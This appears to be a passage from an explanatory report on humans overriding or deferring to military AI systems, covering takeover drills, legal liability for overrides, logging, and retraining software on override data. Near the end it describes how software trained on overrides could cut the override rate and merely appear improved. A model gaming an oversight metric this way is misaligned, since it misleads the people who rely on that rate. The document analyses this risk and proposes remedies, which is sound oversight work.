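Taking over from the machine can slow a force down even when the operator makes no mistakes. Suppose ten missiles are approaching and a battery has to start engaging all of them within 60 seconds. If the software takes 3 seconds for each, it can start engaging all ten in 30 seconds. An operator who takes 15 seconds to approve each shot can start engaging only four, so six get through unengaged. Hawley accepts that automation is necessary against such a mass attack, and warns that an operator who trusts it too little can interfere with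 it.

After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This made another mistake less likely, but Hawley says a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to get authorisation. In his view, the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

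An operator who supervises eight drones and starts flying one by hand leaves the other seven unwatched. The usual answer, that the other drones rarely need help at the same moment, assumes that their problems are independent. If each drone needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once only about 1% of the time. But jamming or bad weather is likely to affect all eight together. At 50 seconds per handover, the operator would not start on the eighth drone for nearly six minutes, and at 50 metres a second it would have flown more than 17 kilometres by then.

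A single command that makes the whole group circle would solve much of this problem, as long as the link works. The commander can also keep a second operator free to take over individual drones. That reduces the number of drones a given staff can use, but relying on one person to fly two at once is probably worse.

A takeover can also leave a gap in a defence built around automatic response. If one of three batteries goes to manual control, the crews of the other two may still expect it to cover its sector at the usual speed. An enemy who notices this weakness could send decoys to make a crew doubt the software and take manual control, then attack while the crew checks each track by hand. The commander should tell neighbouring units about the change and, if possible, have one of them cover the sector before the takeover starts.

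It helps if operators can take over only part of a system. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode because it was mostly all or nothing and gave people few chances to influence an engagement. If a crew could block fire in one corridor while the battery kept defending everywhere else, a takeover would weaken the defence much less.

### Rehearsing a takeover

Hawley found that Army training before 2003 relied on rote drills, and recommends difficult cases that make operators think. A rehearsal should therefore vary the problem and include some runs in which the right decision is to leave the machine alone. A unit could do it in a simulator, or on the real system with its weapons disabled:

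1. Each person says from memory which mode the system is in, who has control and how to take it. Naval Safety Command recommends a similar recital for helmsmen before difficult manoeuvres.
2. The crew work normally for at least an hour. At a time they do not know in advance, the instructor jams the link, feeds in a false track, moves control to another station or makes two vehicles need help at once. In some runs the instructor only sounds a misleading alarm.
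3. The person taking over says "I have control", the person giving it up confirms this, and a third person checks the display.
4. The new operator describes the situation in one sentence and names the next action before carrying it out, unless there are only seconds left.
5. The operator works by hand for ten minutes and then returns control to the machine, with the same confirmations.
6. The instructor compares the slowest time for each step with the time available in a real operation.

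Twenty successful runs are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The unit should repeat the drill at least every few months. Naval Safety Command cites a study which found that crews tend to return to bad habits about six months after a serious accident or scare. The unit should also repeat the drill whenever the software changes or someone joins from a unit with different equipment.

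The clearest sign that a takeover is failing is that the crew cannot immediately agree on who has control. Other signs are a control that has no effect, a change of speed or direction that nobody ordered, and a second transfer before anyone has confirmed the first. When an operator is handling several vehicles, unanswered alerts from the rest of the group are a sign that the operator is overloaded. If any of these signs appear, the person in charge should stop all further transfers, give control to one named station and order the safest action the system can still carry out.

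## Responsibility, records and corrections afterwards

If people die after a commander overrides an AI system or lets it continue, investigators have to work out whether anyone broke the law. The law of war has no special rules for overrides, so lawyers apply the same rules as for any other attack.

### Precautions, command and intent

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the main rules on attacks. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the time and information available, so a crew with seconds to act has to do less checking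 than a staff with weeks.

The state is responsible for any breach of these duties, but a breach is not in itself a war crime (Bo, 2022, *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*). To convict a person, prosecutors must prove a separate crime, such as intentionally attacking civilians, including what the accused knew or intended (the mental element).

The International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. The accused must mean to cause a result or be aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, which the court's judges have interpreted as near certainty. In the *Katanga* case, they excluded people who foresee a risk and accept it, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia included such people, under a standard called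 recklessness. National laws can go further and punish negligence, where someone should have seen a risk but didn't.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of crimes their forces commit if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much easier standard for prosecutors to meet, but a subordinate must first have committed a crime, and on the usual view that subordinate must be a person. An operator who honestly follows a wrong recommendation has probably committed no crime, in which case the doctrine does not apply.

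### Overriding a warning about civilians

Suppose software warns that there are civilians in a building, and a commander overrides the warning and attacks. If the commander wanted to kill the civilians, the attack is clearly a war crime. If the commander believed the warning but was attacking a real military target inside, the attack may be lawful, depending on whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, reads the ICC's rules as requiring that the accused actually judged the harm to be excessive.

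A commander who thought the warning was false has a different defence, because an honest mistake about the facts rules out intent, even if the mistake was unreasonable. But the less reasonable the mistake, the harder it is to persuade judges that it was honest.

In 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool in Gaza to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, cite press reports that commanders approved a strike on him despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The warnings came from people, but a warning from software would raise the same legal question of how the commanders weighed those deaths against the value of the target.

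### Stopping a defence that was needed

If a sailor stops a ship's gun because an incoming missile looks like a friendly aircraft, and the missile kills thirty shipmates, the sailor has almost certainly not committed a war crime. The law of war limits whom a force may attack but doesn't require it to defend itself. The sailor could still face charges under national military law. In the United States, simple neglect can count as dereliction of duty.

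In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired. The captain and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons at the time received reprimands and left the Navy, but faced no criminal penalty. This is probably the closest precedent for a crew that fails to use an automatic defence, although nobody had overridden an engagement.

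### Following a wrong recommendation

The strike on the school in Minab is the most serious recent example of an attack on a target that software reportedly recommended. Louis Perez, a French legal scholar, argues in JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* that the attack broke the duty to take precautions but was not a war crime, because nobody appears to have intended to hit a school. Perez also faults Iran for keeping a school beside a military complex.

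The UN fact-finding mission disagreed in September, finding that the United States had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base next door. According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Someone can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. The mission attributed the crime to a state, on a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial requires, while Perez asked whether any individual could be convicted. The ICC's statute also has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, although its judges have treated some such attacks as attacks on civilians.

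Service members are more likely to be disciplined than prosecuted. After American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined sixteen service members but concluded that no war crime had occurred, according to *Mistakes in War* (2024). People can still be at fault when no crime is found. Human Rights Watch said that the violation at Minab "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military had not taken all feasible precautions.

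### Having no time to override

Bo notes that most national legal systems and the Yugoslavia tribunal hold a person guilty of failing to act only if they were able to act. So if a missile crosses the last 24 kilometres too fast for anyone to intervene, the operator who watched the system fire at a wrongly labelled airliner should not be liable for failing to stop it. Investigators would have to look at whoever allowed the system to fire by itself in that place, which fits the argument that people control such weapons mainly through settings chosen beforehand.

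Suppose a commander approves software that misidentifies 10% of its targets and orders 50 strikes. No single strike is certain to be a mistake, but there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will be. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was practically certain of killing somebody wrongly. The defence could answer that the crime requires intent or knowledge about a particular attack. Perez thinks deliberately using a system with known flaws might amount to indirect intent. But every weapon fails sometimes, so a court that accepted this would have to decide how high an error rate is too high.

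### What lawyers propose

No court is known to have decided whether a commander commits a crime by overriding a military AI system or failing to override one. Lawyers therefore argue from older cases and disagree about whether the law has a gap.

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, sees no special problem when a machine accidentally kills a civilian, because the law does not treat the same accident by a soldier as a war crime. Bo disputes this comparison in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). In an earlier article, Bo argues that autonomous weapons make existing accountability gaps worse, because operators increasingly supervise attacks that they do not fully understand and have little time to stop. Heller's comparison works well for a single accident but is less convincing when a force knows how often its software fails and repeats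 the same mistake hundreds of times.

Scharf and Bazzy propose that judges treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" and apply command responsibility to them. A commander who should have known that a system would attack civilians could then be guilty even if no operator had committed a crime. Their proposal would also count developers and procurement officers as possible commanders. Coco notes that a similar proposal has found no support in practice or case law. The ICC's statute also bars judges from extending crimes by analogy, which is a serious obstacle.

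A new offence would be a more secure basis for criminal liability. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider an offence that requires only negligence, or even no mental element, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. It would cover a commander who ignored obvious signs that software was unreliable, but it could also make officers reluctant to use a system that is safer than the alternative.

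### What a logged warning proves

A logged warning can make it easier to convict a commander who overrode it, but its value to a prosecutor depends on the mental element of the offence. The log shows that the system displayed the warning, but not that the commander believed it.

| Standard | What prosecutors must show | How much the log helps |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | The commander meant to harm civilians, or was practically certain of it | Little, unless other evidence shows that the commander believed the warning |
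| Recklessness | The commander saw a serious risk and accepted it | A lot, if the commander read the warning and it was usually right |
| Negligence | A reasonable commander would have seen the risk | A lot, even if the commander never read it |

Whether it was reasonable to dismiss a warning also depends on how often such warnings are correct. If only one in 13 is correct, as in the earlier example of flagged sites, a commander who dismisses one after a quick check may be acting reasonably, but if nine in ten are correct, dismissing one without any check looks reckless. The log can also help the defence, because an entry such as "The cemetery on the map is now a quarry, checked against this morning's image" is good evidence of an honest belief.

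The claim is therefore about right for recklessness and negligence but mostly wrong for the ICC's usual standard. Most soldiers are far more likely to face their own military's courts than the ICC, so the log could still matter a great deal to them.

### Whether commanders will defer to the machine

If a strike goes wrong, a commander who overrode a warning has left evidence that they knew of the risk, while one who accepted a recommendation to attack has left evidence of an honest mistake. Commanders may therefore best protect their careers by doing whatever the software suggests. Following the software's advice usually protects civilians when it warns of harm to them, but may kill civilians when it recommends a target.

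The Navy reprimanded officers of the *Stark*, which had not fired on the aircraft that attacked it, but disciplined nobody when the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner a year later. Two cases prove little, but a captain who compared them might conclude that holding fire was the greater risk to a career.

On the other hand, Coco cites early experiments in which people who had to answer for their decisions relied less blindly on machines, though later reviews were less conclusive. The participants in the experiments weren't commanders facing a possible trial.

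Coco also mentions a simple remedy, requiring operators to record a full explanation of why they approved the machine's choice of target or decided not to veto it. At 30 seconds each, explanations for 1,000 targets would take only a little over eight hours of staff time. The harder problem is that operators will soon start typing the same phrase each time. Reviewers could discourage this by questioning them about a random sample.

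### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators than on the systems that had confused them.

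The *John S. McCain* collision partly fits this description. The captain and a chief petty officer responsible for training on the steering console pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Both had made mistakes, but nobody faced charges over the console's design, which the Navy later changed.

*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes a "moral buffer", in which a machine between a person and an attack weakens the person's sense of responsibility. An operator could feel little responsibility before a strike and then receive most of the blame for it.

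Arkin and his co-authors think people can prevent such disputes by accepting responsibility in advance. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that it would be unjust to blame a commanding officer for what an autonomous robot did. Arkin and his co-authors reply that the design can make responsibility explicit at every stage. Whoever writes a rule is responsible for it, and whoever turns it into code is responsible for the translation. The operator accepts the mission's obligations before launch. If the operator overrides the governor, the robot becomes an extension of that soldier, who takes full responsibility for what it does.

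This would prevent arguments about who was in charge, but a signature doesn't give anyone more time or information. If a crew signs for a weapon that gives them five seconds to veto a shot, the signature may only make them easier to blame. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop can be "ornamental". According to the Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law*, Bo argues that a treaty should give operators legal duties to act and ensure that they can carry them out.

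It is fair to ask a person to accept responsibility in advance if they have seen the system's error rates, have a control that works in the time available, and can refuse to sign without punishment. Others should sign for their own part. Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that military justice already distinguishes between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and would extend this to designers and buyers. An engineer who ignored a known fault would then be judged more harshly than an operator who had no way to notice it.

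### What to record

A fair judgement afterwards requires a record of what people knew at the time. This is what a useful one might contain for a permitting override:

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System state | Software version, settings, what the screen showed and how old the data was | "Blocked: cemetery. Map 14 months old." |
| Reason | The specific fact behind the override | "Site is now a quarry, image taken at 06:10." |
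| Time | When the warning appeared, and when people asked for, approved and carried out the override | 07:02, 07:04, 07:07, 07:09 |
| Authority | Who asked, who approved, under which rule, and who objected | Operator and battalion commander, no objections |
| Outcome | What happened, and how staff know | "Launcher destroyed, seen on drone video. No sign of civilians, but trees hid part of the site." |

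Software can record the times and the system's state automatically. The operator should dictate the reason before learning the result, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they knew it all along. If there is no time during the attack, the operator can dictate it within the hour and mark the entry as late.

Arkin's design would report permitting overrides automatically, but a unit should also record the warnings staff obeyed and the recommendations they accepted. Without those records, nobody can tell whether ten overrides came from twelve warnings or from a thousand.

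Someone outside the unit also has to be able to read the record. In July, members of Congress were still demanding the Pentagon's findings on the Minab school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

### Why outcomes mislead

The outcome often says little about whether an override was right, because staff seldom learn what would have happened otherwise.

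The cases that staff learn about can be unrepresentative. Suppose operators stop 100 attacks, 60 rightly and 40 wrongly. Wrongful stops may be easier to discover, because a real enemy may reveal itself later by attacking. If staff learn the truth about half of the wrongful stops but only a tenth of the rightful ones, they will know of 20 wrongful stops and 6 rightful ones. Operators would then appear to be wrong 77% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

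Knowing the outcome of a decision also distorts how people judge it. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as better when the patient survived, even though the doctor had known the same facts in both cases. Reviewers should therefore judge an override before they learn its outcome.

A force can recover part of the missing information by rerunning the software on the recorded data. Investigators might discover, for example, that a system would have changed its classification ten seconds later, as the British inquiry thought Patriot probably would have done with the Tornado. A replay cannot show how the enemy would have reacted. When attacks are stopped, a drone could also follow a random sample of the targets to find out what they were. This is expensive, but even 20 randomly chosen cases may be more informative than 200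 that came to light by accident.

### When overriding becomes routine

If staff keep overriding the same limit, the limit may be bad, or they may have stopped paying attention to it. The override rate alone does not show which. Suppose a limit produces 200 warnings in a month and staff override 190 of them. If 180 of the warnings were false, staff overrode at least 10 genuine ones, and the limit mostly wastes their time. If only 100 were false, they overrode at least 90 genuine ones, and the limit has almost no effect.

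Each override that ends well makes the next one easier. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. NASA had repeatedly accepted damage to the seals on its rockets, partly because earlier flights had survived it. The F-35 squadrons that flew despite bad or missing records faced a similar danger, although many of their warnings were false.

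Reviewers can spot some signs of routine overriding without knowing whether each warning was correct. Staff may decide in two seconds, copy the same reason from one record to the next, or override serious warnings at the same rate as less serious ones. If they take longer over serious warnings and give specific reasons, the problem is more likely to be the limit itself.

### Training software on overrides

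If developers train software on human overrides as corrections, it may learn people's mistakes too. In the earlier example of a machine that is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer reverses 59 of 1,000 outputs, and only 10 of those reversals are right. Software that learned to copy all 59 would learn 49 mistakes. It would also treat the 10 errors that the reviewer let through as correct.

The override rate would then probably fall, because the software's outputs would match its reviewers' judgments more often. The software would seem to have improved to anyone who looked only at that rate.

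To avoid this, experts with better information should label a mixture of overridden and accepted cases without knowing which were overridden. Developers can train on those labels and test the new version on cases it has not seen. Arkin and colleagues would allow no learning during a mission and would explain every changed rule to the operator before the next mission. Much current AI has no explicit rules to explain, but developers can still give operators a list of test cases in which the new version behaves differently from the old one.

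### Changing the limit, the training or the person

A unit can use its records to decide what to correct:

1. Reviewers who do not know the outcome look at what the operator could see and decide what they would have done. They note whether there was enough time.
2. They check the system's data. If a map or database entry was wrong, somebody corrects it at the source before anyone changes a rule.
3. They look at other cases involving the same limit, including those where staff obeyed it. If most operators override it and the reviewers usually agree with them, whoever set the limit should change it.
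4. If most operators override it and the reviewers usually disagree, the unit should change the training. It should also check whether the display or the workload is causing the mistakes.
5. If one operator does much worse than colleagues with similar cases and training, that person may need coaching or a different job. The numbers have to be large enough, because three bad overrides in ten against a colleague's one in ten could easily be chance.
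6. If someone knowingly broke the law or ignored a serious risk, the case goes to investigators. An honest mistake does not.
7. Before adopting a new limit, the unit tests it on old cases, including those where the old limit prevented harm. It sets a date to check the results.

People will write less honest records if they expect every entry to be used against them. The U.S. military already separates safety investigations, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality, from legal ones. It could also promise confidentiality for the reasons operators give after an override, while leaving the automatic record available to prosecutors. Prosecutors would find some evidence of intent harder to obtain, but units would learn about many more of the mistakes they can correct.
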